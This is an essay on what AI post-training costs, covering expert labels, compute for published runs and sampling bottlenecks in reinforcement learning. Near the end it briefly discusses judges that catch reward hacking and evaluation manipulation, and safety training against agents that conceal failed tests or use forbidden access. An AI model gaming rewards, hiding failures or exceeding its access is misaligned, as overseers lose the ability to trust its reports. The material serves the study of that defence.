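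The remaining reasons concern how much people contribute. Greenblatt thinks that even fairly weak models speed up making data more than they speed up other research, and that environments have therefore improved mostly because of better models and better methods of building them. Xiaomi, for example, used agents to audit its coding tasks for leaks. Greenblatt also thinks that most labelling requires decent general judgement rather than more expertise than the model has. Skills also seem to transfer between fields, since Anthropic's models keep improving in mathematics and security even though it does not appear to hire large numbers of mathematicians or security experts as labellers. Greenblatt allows that this transfer may depend on having labels in some other field.

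DePue draws the opposite conclusion from nearly the same example, attributing OpenAI's lead in mathematics and Anthropic's in cybersecurity to focused data collection, including custom tasks and environments. Neither source gives spending figures for those fields. The two may not disagree, since researchers and models can build custom tasks with little help from paid experts.

The 25% figure is Greenblatt's judgement, and no experiment has tested it. It is a bold claim because $100 million is far below what the largest buyers appear to spend. If five companies account for $6 billion of DePue's $7 billion, they spend $1.2 billion each, and the limit would remove more than 90% of that. But a slowdown close to 25% would be large relative to the savings. A year of progress would take about 16 months, and each company would save about $1.1 billion, which is around 6% of what OpenAI spent on research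 and development in 2025. Even a much smaller slowdown could make the labels worth buying, so developers could be right to keep paying experts even if Greenblatt is right that experts are not the main source of progress.

### A forecast of $100 billion

DePue expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, partly because useful data is becoming scarce. Models improve when developers increase computing and data together, but only about 300 trillion tokens of useful public text exist, and developers are also running out of hard tasks with checkable answers. DePue argues that developers will have to pay for much of the remaining knowledge because it is in private files or people's heads. DePue adds that data becomes more valuable as models improve, because a dataset that lets a system do all of a job instead of 99% of it can justify a price that was previously too high.

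Going from $7 billion to $100 billion requires 14-fold growth, or nearly a doubling every year for four years. DePue calls growth of more than tenfold "quite reasonable", but tenfold would only reach $70 billion. The forecast also depends on developers investing in data on the same scale as in computing. DePue believes spending is already moving that way, but OpenAI alone expected to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about seven times DePue's total for all vendors. A method that learned from less data would weaken the forecast further, though DePue thinks such advances are slow and hard to predict.

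DePue also defines data more broadly than Greenblatt does. The $100 billion would cover experts' pay, licences for private datasets and other collection costs. A developer that licenses a company's old records gets the results of past human work, but nobody judges the model's behaviour in the process. DePue's forecast could therefore come true even if spending on careful human oversight stayed flat.

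### One numerator, three denominators

Figures for Mercor's sales and Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs are both available for the first half of 2026, so they can be compared over the same period. The table divides Mercor's $614 million in sales to all its clients by three amounts. The last row uses an invented share for final runs, only to show the effect.

| Anthropic's spending, first half of 2026 | Amount | Mercor's sales as a percentage |
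|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.945 billion | 7% |
| R&D compute (estimate) | $4.5 billion to $6 billion | 10% to 14% |
| Final runs, if they took a tenth of R&D compute | $450 million to $600 million | 102% to 136% |

The 7% is an upper limit on Anthropic's payments to Mercor as a share of its spending on computing. The actual share was lower, because Mercor also sold to OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others. The 7% does not cover all of Anthropic's spending on human data, because Anthropic also buys from other vendors and may employ people directly. But a broader comparison also suggests that Anthropic spent much less on human data than on computing. DePue's figure of $7 billion a year is $3.5 billion for six months, so all the vendors together sold about 39% as much to all their customers as Anthropic alone spent on compute and infrastructure. None of these percentages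 measures how much the data improved the models.

Zhu and Kang are right if data spending is compared with the cost of computing for final runs, which is the relevant comparison for someone who repeats a known recipe and has to buy new labels. Greenblatt is right about the size of data spending if it is compared with the cost of a frontier developer's whole research programme, including experiments and researchers' pay. DePue's forecast also uses this broader comparison, and it will come true only if data spending grows from a small fraction of the computing budget to a significant one.

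## What published training runs cost

A few developers publish enough about individual runs for outsiders to estimate part of the cost. They usually give the number of chips, the training time and a rental price, so the cost of computing is fairly easy to work out. Labeling costs are harder to estimate because much of the data in these runs was reused, generated by a program or written by another model.

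### From Llama 2 to reasoning models

In Interconnects' *The state of post-training in 2025* (2025), Lambert estimates that Meta spent well under $1 million on post-training the first Llama model in early 2023, $10 million to $20 million on Llama 2 later that year, and more than $50 million on Llama 3.1 in 2024. Lambert based these estimates of whole-programme costs mainly on headcount and data. At Lambert's price of roughly $5 to $20 per human preference, Llama 2's 1.4 million preference pairs alone would have cost $7 million to $28 million. The upper end exceeds the estimate for the whole project, so Meta probably paid closer to $5. Llama 3.1 used a similar amount of preference data, but about 200 people worked on its post-training. If each person cost $250,000 a year, a figure invented for illustration, a year of their work would cost $50 million.

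According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. At that ratio, a developer could triple its post-training compute and increase its total training compute by about 2%.

Reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, changed this from about September 2024. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute. In its example, a model needs $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. With the new techniques, a model could match that performance with $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. The ratio of pretraining to post-training spending falls from 100 to 10 because pretraining spending falls. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold saving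 is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

Developers also started spending more on post-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could scale up reasoning training tenfold every four months. If reasoning training started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and tripling it again would double total training compute. Epoch AI therefore expected growth at that rate to last little more than a year. Lambert thought in early 2025 that post-training could already account for 40% or more of the compute in models like OpenAI's o1, which would put the ratio of pretraining to post-training compute at 1.5 or lower.

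### Chip-hours at DeepSeek and Ai2

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) contains one of the clearest budgets. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, and for about 80 hours to train R1. Creating the SFT data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000 at $2 an hour. This excludes trial runs on a smaller model and the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3, which reportedly cost $5.576 million, about 19 times that total.

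Most of R1's labels came from programs and models. DeepSeek collected about 800,000 examples for SFT. For the 600,000 reasoning examples, a partly trained R1 wrote several answers to each prompt, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones, using either fixed rules or DeepSeek-V3 to judge them. An older DeepSeek model wrote candidate tests for checking code, and DeepSeek filtered the tests using solutions that people had submitted to programming websites.

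DeepSeek also employed annotators, who rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a more conversational style. A model then imitated their rewrites, and people checked the results. DeepSeek doesn't report how many hours these people worked or what they were paid. At $100 each, 2,940 labels would cost as much as DeepSeek's $294,000 of computing, so even a modest amount of expert work could have cost more.

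The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that releases its models, data and code, counts more of the work around its runs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ai2 reserved 1,024 H100 chips for about 56 days to produce its 32-billion-parameter Think model. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. Post-training took about nine of the 56 days, or $442,000 at the same rate. Ai2 later continued reinforcement learning for 21 days on 224 chips to produce Olmo 3.1 Think, adding about $226,000. The extra training lowered the ratio of pretraining cost to post-training cost from about 5.2 to 3.5.

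The R1 and Olmo ratios are not directly comparable. Ai2 counts the cost of the whole cluster, even though pretraining used only half of it for the first 9.5 days. It also counts crashes, evaluation and repeated runs. During SFT, for example, Ai2 tried four learning rates (the setting that controls the size of each weight change), using 256 chips for 36 hours per trial. Each trial cost about $18,000, and someone who already knew a good setting could skip most of them. But the $2.75 million excludes the cost of developing the recipe, which Ai2 did on smaller models.

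Hourly prices add another source of error. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the cloud provider RunPod's April 2026 price of $2.49 per H100-hour. At that price, Ai2's 56 days would cost $3.4 million. The paper also cites DeepScaleR, an open reasoning model whose developers reported that 3,800 hours on older A100 chips cost about $4,500, or $1.18 an hour. Chip-hours are therefore safer to compare than dollars, provided the chips are the same.

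### MiniMax-M1 and the $100 label

MiniMax trained its reasoning model M1 with reinforcement learning on 512 H800 chips for three weeks, at a rental cost of $534,700, according to *MiniMax-M1* (2025). Zhu and Kang round this to $500,000 and compare it with the price of labelling M1's roughly 140,000 training samples. At an assumed $100 each, the labels would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

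The comparison depends on two assumptions, the price of a label and the share of samples that need a new one:

**ratio = samples × share needing a new human label × price per label / compute cost**

Here is the result for M1, using the exact compute cost:

| Share needing a new human label | At $5 per label | At $100 per label |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3 | 26 |
| 10% | 0.13 | 2.6 |
| 1% | 0.013 | 0.26 |

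If every sample needed a new label, labels and computing would cost the same at $3.82 per label. That is far too little to pay an expert to solve a competition problem, so $100 is not an absurd price. Zhu and Kang point out that labels would still cost about three times as much as computing if their estimate were ten times too high. But if the price and the share of samples needing new labels were both ten times too high, labels would cost only about a quarter as much as computing.

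The share is the weaker assumption. MiniMax took nearly 50,000 mathematics problems, with reference solutions, from public sources and official competitions. It used the same software to generate about 53,000 logic puzzles and check the answers. It collected another 30,000 programming problems from public websites and had a model write tests where none existed. Several thousand software tasks came from public code repositories. These four groups add up to nearly 140,000 samples, so Zhu and Kang's count probably covers only tasks with automatic checks. MiniMax also trained M1 on 25,000 general tasks, which a reward model graded.

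People had already done much of the work behind this data, such as writing competition problems and fixing bugs, so MiniMax didn't have to commission it. MiniMax did use human annotators to build benchmarks for its reward model, with several blind judgements for some comparisons, but it doesn't disclose how many labels those benchmarks needed or what they cost. The $14 million is therefore an estimate of the cost of replacing the labels, and MiniMax probably spent much less on them.

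The compute figure also leaves out an earlier stage, in which MiniMax continued pretraining an existing model on 7.5 trillion tokens before reinforcement learning. A standard approximation for the number of operations is 6 × active parameters × tokens, where the active parameters are the weights the model uses for each token. M1 has 45.9 billion active parameters, which gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, this stage would have cost about $4.6 million, nearly nine times the cost of the reinforcement learning. Adding it to the compute bill lowers Zhu and Kang's ratio to 2.7, even with every label priced at $100.

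Choosing the mathematics problems also took computing. A strong model attempted each candidate problem ten times, and MiniMax dropped those the model always failed or nearly always solved. The problems MiniMax kept required about 500,000 attempts alone.

### SkyRL-SQL and the cost of reused data

Zhu and Kang's other example is a much smaller run. In *SkyRL-SQL*, Liu, Hegde and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn plain-language questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, using only about 600 examples. Zhu and Kang put the computing at $360 and the annotations at $60,000, or 167 times as much. The price per label hardly matters here, since 600 labels would cost more than the computing at any price above 60 cents each.

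The source of the examples matters much more. lecunyin's *Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-SkyRL-SQL* describes repeating the recipe on four GPUs with the project's set of 653 examples. Accuracy on a separate test rose from 38.4% to 69.8% after ten weight updates. The examples ran against databases from OmniSQL, an earlier project with 2.5 million synthetic training examples. If the 653 examples came from that collection, which seems likely, a model wrote them and nobody paid $60,000 for annotations.

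Existing labels can still need expensive corrections. For *ReViSQL* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), SQL experts checked 2,500 training examples from BIRD, a widely used public dataset of questions and SQL queries. Over two to four rounds of independent correction, they found errors in 61.1% of the examples. With the same algorithm, training on the corrected data raised accuracy by 8.2% to 13.9%. At $100 per example, these corrections would cost $250,000.

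An AI auditor could not do all of this work. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL* reports that OpenAI's o3 was usually right when it flagged an error but caught only 24.5% of the errors that people flagged. Finding a wrong reference query often took an expert who understood the question. The usual reward was also flawed because it checks only whether a query returns the right result on one database. In a pilot run, 32.8% of the positive rewards went to queries that were not fully equivalent to the correct one. To catch these, the team added a solver that tests for equivalence, at less than 0.1% of the training cost.

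### Smaller runs with itemised costs

Some small projects separate costs that larger developers combine. *DeepTrans* (2025) describes training a translation model on 16 Nvidia H20 chips for about 2,000 chip-hours. Eight chips trained the model and the other eight ran DeepSeek-V3 to score the translations, so AI labels accounted for roughly half of the computing.

*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent that researches questions and writes reports, which cost about $1,700 to train. Calls to commercial models cost $180, and nearly all the rest went on 750 chip-hours of reinforcement learning. DR Tulu, a comparable agent, cost more than $30,000. The new method produced more detailed rubrics, so training took only 140 steps instead of 1,900. It used 6.8 times fewer samples and cost 17 times less. Better labels can therefore reduce spending on computing, even though they can also add costs of their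 own.

*LeAct* (2026) describes a method for teaching a language model to reason about games such as poker from expert moves. One round of training on flop hold'em, a simplified form of poker, took about 22 chip-hours of sampling, 8 of scoring, 30 of SFT and 4 of evaluation. The experts were programs that compute strong play, and for some simpler games they needed two hours or less on an ordinary processor. The reported experiments took about 1,500 chip-hours in total, but the whole project took 5,000 because of failed experiments and searches for good settings.

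SFT costs less than reinforcement learning for most developers, but *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for Evon, a model for English and eight Indian languages. SFT took about 17,205 chip-hours and reinforcement learning only 763. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics and science, but it also raised the share of English replies from 8.7% to 91.7% on questions that ask for an answer from a passage in an Indian language, because the rewards did not require the requested language. A separate experiment with a language reward fixed this, but that version has not been released. Anyone who wanted to copy the repaired model would also have to pay for that experiment.

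### The runs side by side

The table gives the known costs of these runs and of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 post-training project. Lambert puts its cost at over $1 million, even though Ai2 bought no human data for it. "Disclosed" includes simple arithmetic on a developer's own figures, and "estimated" means a missing quantity or price came from elsewhere. Where a developer gives one combined figure for sampling and gradient updates, it is in the sampling column.

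| Run | Sampling | Labels | Gradient updates | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, $10 million to $20 million in all (estimated) | Unknown | $7 million to $28 million (estimated) | Unknown | Pretraining (unknown) |
| Llama 3.1, over $50 million in all (estimated) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Pretraining (unknown) |
| Tülu 3, over $1 million in all (estimated) | Unknown | No human data bought (disclosed); AI labels (unknown) | Unknown | Pretraining (unknown) |
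| *DeepSeek-R1* | $284,000, with updates (disclosed) | $10,000 of computing for SFT data (disclosed); human work (unknown) | In sampling figure; split unknown | V3 base model, $5.576 million (disclosed); trial runs and staff (unknown) |
| *MiniMax-M1* | $534,700, with updates (disclosed) | $14 million if all were new, at $100 each (estimated); actual cost unknown | In sampling figure; split unknown | Continued pretraining, $4.6 million (estimated); SFT and staff (unknown) |
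| SkyRL-SQL | $360, with updates (estimated) | $60,000 if all were new, at $100 each (estimated); actual cost unknown | In sampling figure; split unknown | Failed experiments and staff (unknown) |
| Olmo 3.1 Think | $668,000, with updates and evaluation (disclosed) | Unknown | In sampling figure; split unknown | Pretraining, $2.3 million (disclosed); recipe development and staff (unknown) |
| Xiaomi's larger MiMo-V2.6 | About $1.1 million (disclosed) | $330,000 for grading (disclosed); human work (unknown) | About $1.1 million (disclosed) | Building tasks, early experiments and staff (unknown) |
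| Evon | 763 chip-hours, with RL updates (disclosed) | Unknown | 17,205 chip-hours for SFT (disclosed) | Staff (unknown) |
| *DeepTrans* | About 1,000 chip-hours, with updates (disclosed) | About 1,000 chip-hours (disclosed) | In sampling figure; split unknown | Failed experiments and staff (unknown) |
| *DEEPRUBRIC* | About $1,500, with updates (disclosed) | $180 in calls to models (disclosed) | In sampling figure; split unknown | Failed experiments and staff (unknown) |
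| *LeAct*, one round | 22 chip-hours (disclosed) | 8 chip-hours for scoring (disclosed) | 30 chip-hours (disclosed) | 3,500 chip-hours of failed experiments and searches across the project (disclosed); staff (unknown) |

Only Xiaomi and *LeAct* report sampling separately from gradient updates, and none of the developers gives a price for human labels. Apart from Lambert's estimates, almost none of the figures include salaries. In Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of development costs. If post-training had the same split, salaries would add 41% to 96% to a bill that covered only hardware and energy. The share could be higher for a small run, since a researcher may spend weeks preparing one that uses a few hundred dollars' worth of computing.

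### How distillation moves the bill

In distillation, a student model is trained on the answers of a stronger model, the teacher. The student's developer pays mainly to generate those answers, so its budget doesn't include what the teacher's developer spent on the labels, environments and failed experiments behind them.

The table of chip-hours in *LeAct* omits work done by outside models. For one small poker game, the project's own chips spent eight hours generating the first training examples. For flop hold'em, Claude models wrote the initial reasoning on Anthropic's chips, so the table lists less than one chip-hour and leaves out the price of the calls to Claude. Similarly, in *DeepTrans*, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the 4,000 translations for an SFT stage that took about one chip-hour.

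In the largest reported case, MiniMax allegedly extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. By Anthropic's count, which Denain and Wu cite, that was more than either DeepSeek or Moonshot, another Chinese developer, extracted. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens of output at a hypothetical price of $10 per million, the whole set would cost $260,000, while human-written answers at even $5 each would cost $65 million. How many exchanges MiniMax used for training is unknown, as is whether any went into M1, so these figures don't estimate its savings.

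A lab can use its own models as the teacher. DeepSeek's 800,000 SFT examples came largely from its own models, so it paid both to develop the teacher and to generate the examples. The $10,000 of compute for that data is just over a cent per example. This is a fair marginal cost for someone who already has the teacher, but it leaves out nearly all the cost of developing a teacher whose answers are worth copying.

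### What the authors would be owed

In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate the cost of paying people to write a model's training text from scratch. They assume that people write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time for thought, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. That comes to about a fifth of a cent per word, or $2.1 billion for a trillion words.

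"The Most Expensive Part of an LLM Should Be Its Training Data" estimates that paying people to write the training data for 64 language models from 2016 to 2024 would generally cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training them. The multiple is 300 for GPT-4 and 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3. These estimates use deliberately low prices. By the same method, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560 to write, although its publisher spent $32 million on the 15th edition, excluding printing.

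Kandpal and Raffel use these figures to argue that developers should compensate the people whose writing they train on. They estimate what developers ought to pay, mostly for pretraining text that is now almost free, so their calculation doesn't cover what developers spend on post-training or what careful judgements of a model's answers would cost.

Replacing a dataset can cost far more than its developer spent creating it, as DeepSeek's SFT data shows. The 800,000 examples contain about 4.3 billion tokens. If each token counts as a word, paying people to write them at Kandpal and Raffel's rate would cost $9.2 million, about 920 times what DeepSeek spent on computing to create the data. Zhu and Kang's $14 million figure for M1 is also a replacement cost, but for labels instead of text. Such figures are useful to a developer that has to commission new data, for example because no existing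 dataset or teacher model covers the behaviour it wants to train.

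## Why sampling takes more time than gradient updates

Most developers publish a single compute figure that covers both sampling and gradient updates. Engineers who build training software time the two separately. In nearly all their measurements, sampling takes at least half the time in each training step, even though generating a token takes about a third as many arithmetic operations as training on it.

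### One step, timed

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollPacker*, timed the training of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 32 H800 chips, with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. Each step goes like this:

1. The model writes eight responses to each of 128 prompts, or 1,024 in all.
2. A scorer marks each response, using a rule for mathematics, tests for code, and a judge model with 7 billion parameters for open-ended tasks.
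3. The trainer computes each response's advantage over its group. If two of the eight responses are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6.
4. The trainer uses the advantages to update the weights.
5. The trainer sends the new weights to the sampler, which starts on the next prompts.

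In this synchronous form of training, each stage waits for the one before it. Gao and colleagues divided the time as follows:

| Task | Sampling | Scoring | Gradient updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 72% | 5% | 23% |
| Code | 66% | 13% | 21% |
| Open-ended, with an AI judge | 71% | 7% | 22% |

In other measurements, sampling took from about half to more than 95% of training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (Jiang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2026) found that it took at least 50% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four of Nvidia's older A40 chips. *SortedRL* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a general figure of up to 70% for responses of 16,000 tokens. *History Rhymes* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured 32-billion-parameter models and found 84% for code and 91% for mathematics with a limit of 16,000 tokens, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 or more.

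Model size probably explains little of this range. *TAILROLL* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that sampling took 50% of the time with a 14-billion-parameter model and 55% with a 32-billion-parameter model, on the same workload and Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Response length matters more, and the maximum length allowed is a poor guide to the actual length. Three quarters of the responses in Gao and colleagues' runs were shorter than about 1,100 tokens, whereas the average response in He and colleagues' mathematics run grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps.

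Uneven response lengths also raise sampling's share of the time. In the *TAILROLL* measurements, sampling took 66% of the time on competition mathematics, where the median response had 5,434 tokens, but 76% on a mixture of tasks where the median was only 366. The mixture had a much longer tail, with its 99th percentile at about 18 times the median, so chips spent more time waiting for a few long responses.

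Xiaomi's coding agents are an exception, since sampling and updates for them cost the company almost the same. One likely reason is that agents' transcripts contain a lot of tool output. The trainer has to process that text, but the sampler only has to read it, which is much faster than generating it.

### Fewer operations, more time

For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations, one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Training on a token takes about 6N, with 2N used to run the model over the text again and 4N to work out how each weight should change. If chips worked equally fast in both stages, updates would take three quarters of the total time.

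Updates can take most of the arithmetic operations in a successful run. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) trained small Qwen models on mathematics and deliberately varied how they divided operations among sampling, updates and scoring. In their best runs with rule-based scoring, updates took about 72% of the operations. Because they varied this share deliberately, 72% isn't a typical value.

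Chips are much slower at generation because a model writes one token at a time, and for every token the chip has to read the weights from memory. *EfficientRollout* (2026) uses a standard approximation for the time this takes:

**time ≈ the larger of (bytes moved / memory bandwidth) and (operations / arithmetic speed)**

A model with 14 billion parameters stored in two bytes each takes up 28 gigabytes. An H800 can read about 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading the weights takes 8.4 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token would take about 0.03 milliseconds at the chip's peak speed, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

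Sampling software reduces this waste by working on many responses at once, so that each reading of the weights produces a token for every response. With 15 responses, the chip in this example would reach about 5% of its peak speed, and it would need about 300 to reach the peak. Real chips do worse because each response also has its own cache of intermediate results, which the chip must read for every new token. The cache grows with the response and takes up memory, which limits how many responses a chip can handle at once. Gradient updates avoid the problem because the text already exists, so the trainer can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights.

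The time per token is proportional to the number of operations divided by the utilisation. Suppose the chips reach 5% utilisation in sampling and 30% in updates. The relative time per token is then 2N / 0.05 = 40N for sampling and 6N / 0.30 = 20N for updates, so sampling takes twice as long as updates, or two thirds of the total time. In the table, utilisation stays at 30% for updates and varies only for sampling.

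| Utilisation in sampling | Sampling time / update time | Sampling's share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 50% |
| 5% | 2 | 67% |
| 2% | 5 | 83% |
| 1% | 10 | 91% |

Sampling takes longer than gradient updates whenever its utilisation is less than a third of theirs. These modest differences in utilisation are enough to account for most of the measured range in sampling's share of the time, from 50% for a small model to 91% for long mathematical reasoning.

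Published utilisation figures seldom help to check the assumption. Gao and colleagues and He and colleagues both used veRL, an open-source training package. *Planner-R1* (2025) explains that veRL reports utilisation only for gradient updates, so the reported figure can be respectable even when the chips used for sampling do very little arithmetic.

Buying more chips is an expensive way to speed up sampling. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the number of chips for sampling, training became only 1.2 to 1.3 times faster. Extra chips can generate some of the responses in parallel, but the tokens within each response still have to be generated in order.

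### Waiting and wasted samples

The calculation so far assumes that every chip stays busy until sampling ends. In one production workload with a 32-billion-parameter model, Cheng and colleagues found that waiting for the slowest group of chips wasted about half of all chip time. If chips reach 5% utilisation while they work but are idle for half of the sampling stage, sampling uses 80N per token instead of 40N, and its share rises from 67% to 80%.

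Distributing the responses among chips more cleverly doesn't necessarily help. Gholipour and colleagues gave the scheduler in their *TAILROLL* experiments the exact length of every response in advance, and the sampling time changed by no more than 0.2%. In all their workloads, the longest response took longer than the average chip's share of the work, so it determined when sampling ended.

Some finished responses also teach the model nothing, because every response in their group has the same score. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance of this happening in a group of G independent attempts is:

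**chance of no signal = p^G + (1 − p)^G**

The chance that all eight attempts at a problem get the same score is under 1% if the model solves it half the time, but 43% if the model solves it nine times out of ten. More sampling is therefore wasted as the model improves and more problems become easy for it. If the trainer discards 43% of the groups, sampling takes as much hardware time as about 140N operations for every token trained on, compared with 20N for updating. Sampling then takes 88% of the time, although updates need three times as many operations per token.

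### Four ways to cut the cost

Even a large increase in sampling speed has a limited effect on the whole step. If sampling takes 70% of the time, doubling its speed makes the step about 1.5 times faster. Removing it would make the step 3.3 times faster.

Asynchronous training runs sampling and updates at the same time on separate chips. The trainer uses whichever groups have finished while the sampler continues with others. In their survey of 80 methods, Gholipour and colleagues list a 2.77-fold increase in throughput for AReaL, an open-source system of this kind. But responses still have to wait for a free chip or for slower responses to finish. *TAILROLL* reports that the idle share of sampling chips rose from 17% in synchronous training to 27% when the trainer could use data two steps old.

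The main risk is training on responses written by an earlier version of the model, when a gradient update should reflect what the current model tends to do. Trainers correct for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. As the two models diverge, these ratios vary more and the updates become noisier, which can make training unstable.

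RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026), a system for large training runs, keeps finished groups of samples in a buffer and records how many updates have passed since the oldest token in each group was generated. It discards groups when that count exceeds a limit.

Researchers disagree about how strict the limit on delay should be. A delay of one step is widely proven to preserve accuracy, according to He and colleagues, while Gao and colleagues say that relaxing synchronisation often reduces accuracy and stability. The survey lists one method that remained stable with a delay of 128 steps, but it found no comparison of two methods at the same delay. For a new task, a team has to find a safe limit by experiment, which uses up some of the savings.

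Speculative decoding speeds up sampling without using old data for training. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the model in training checks them in one pass. It accepts or rejects each token by a rule that leaves the probabilities of the final text unchanged. Cheng and colleagues made whole training runs 1.4 to 2.3 times faster with an improved version of this method.

The simpler version depends on spare arithmetic capacity, so it helps least when a chip is already handling many responses. Cheng and colleagues found no gain, or even a loss, at 128 responses per worker, a common setting in their cluster. *WAR* (2026) reports the same reversal for large batches.

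Earlier responses to the same prompt can also supply the drafts. *NgramRL* (Pandey, Park and colleagues, 2026) used this method to generate between 3.6 and 7.8 tokens in each forward pass once training had settled down. The method needs prompts to repeat, because a run that goes through them only once has no earlier responses to copy from. Sources differ on how often prompts repeat. He and colleagues describe runs that go through the prompts 50 to 100 times, whereas Cheng and colleagues say once or twice is typical.

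Early stopping ends attempts that seem unlikely to be useful. The survey describes ESPO, which stops an attempt when signals computed during sampling suggest that it is failing. ESPO generated over 20% fewer tokens and improved accuracy. Stopping attempts at random at the same rate gave a score of 42.4% on a mathematics competition, compared with 46.3% for ESPO, so it mattered which attempts were stopped. ESPO's rate of stopping attempts that would have succeeded was 2.7%.

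Gao and colleagues postpone long responses instead of abandoning them. Their system starts 25% more prompts than it needs, and 25% more responses to each, then keeps the first to finish. Prompts that take too long go into occasional separate rounds, where every response can run to the end. Together with other changes, this made training 2.03 to 2.56 times faster than with veRL. Keeping the eight fastest of ten responses to a prompt favours short answers, so the method doesn't change only the order of the data, as they argue it does. Accuracy was nearly identical in their tests, but it could differ on a task where long answers differ systematically from short ones.

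Reusing old samples avoids some generation. POPO, another method in the survey, replaces groups that carry no signal with useful groups from earlier steps. It matched the accuracy of methods that keep sampling until they have enough useful groups, while generating about 30% as many samples.

Using only old samples is much riskier. Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, saved every response from a successful run and repeated the same updates on a fresh copy of the original model. Accuracy rose at first, then fell to nearly zero by step 100. The updates had amplified small differences between the copy and the model that wrote the responses.

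When Sheng and colleagues instead trained the copy to imitate all the saved responses, right and wrong alike, it closely followed the original run. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training on only the responses from the last of 1,000 steps brought the copy within one percentage point of the final result on three benchmarks. Others can therefore copy a finished run cheaply if its developer publishes the samples, but this doesn't reduce the cost of the first run.

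The four gains don't simply multiply. Asynchronous training makes drafts less accurate because the model changes before they are used, and early stopping removes some of the long responses that speculative decoding would have accelerated. Results also depend on the comparison. According to the survey, one system was 1.53 to 20.57 times faster than its baseline, depending on the configuration.

### When scoring becomes expensive

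Scoring took between 5% and 13% of the time in Gao and colleagues' measurements, and Cheng and colleagues treat it as negligible. Its share grows when other stages get faster. If sampling for the code task became three times faster and nothing else changed, scoring's share would rise from 13% to 23%.

Scoring time depends heavily on the type of judge. A reward model that only reads a response can process all the tokens in parallel, much as a trainer does. A judge that writes out its reasoning has to generate tokens one by one, like the model being trained. Suppose a judge of the same size writes 2,000 tokens about each 4,000-token response, at the same speed. If sampling took 70% of the time and scoring almost none before this judge was added, scoring would then take about a quarter of the new total.

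A reward model that scores text without generating any can still use a lot of compute if it is larger than the model being trained. Wilhelm and Kao also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter reward model that graded the steps of each solution. Gradient updates took about 44% of the operations in the best runs, instead of 72%, partly because grading took a substantial share.

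The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding system for professional work such as spreadsheets and presentations. A judge with tools opens the files, checks the calculations and sources, and marks each criterion in a rubric. An integrity judge also looks for shortcuts and efforts to manipulate the evaluation, and any attempt where it finds them gets no reward. This defends against reward hacking but adds scoring work to every attempt.

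Software tests can delay training even when they need few chips. *Sandman* (2026) describes a production system in which a coding agent works in one isolated environment, and the trainer then applies its changes in another to run the tests. If an environment is slow to start, the attempt holds one of a limited number of slots for longer, so fewer attempts finish per hour.

Human review is far slower than any of these. According to Cheng and colleagues, a training step for a 32-billion-parameter model typically uses about 8,000 responses. Zhang and colleagues report that sampling for a model of that size usually takes 15 to 20 minutes. If a person needed five minutes per response, reviewing all 8,000 would take 667 hours, or nearly seven hours for a team of 100. Reviewing a random 1% would take 80 people five minutes. People can therefore check a small sample during training, but to influence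 every score they have to work in advance, by writing rubrics or labelling data for a reward model.

### Long agent tasks in safety training

Some behaviours that safety researchers want to prevent, such as concealing a failed test or using forbidden access, appear only after an agent has worked for a long time. Training against them can require complete attempts at long tasks. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes training on software tasks with 64 attempts at each of 16 tasks in a batch. At 130,000 tokens per attempt, the middle of Xiaomi's range, such a batch would contain 133 million tokens but cover only 16 situations.

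Training on rare behaviour requires even more sampling. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 1% of attempts and the reward measures nothing else. A group of eight attempts has a 92% chance of containing no misbehaviour, in which case it provides no signal. A researcher would have to sample about 13 million tokens for each useful group, compared with about 1 million if the agent misbehaved half the time. Tasks that provoke the behaviour more often would reduce the sampling needed, but the training would then cover less typical situations.

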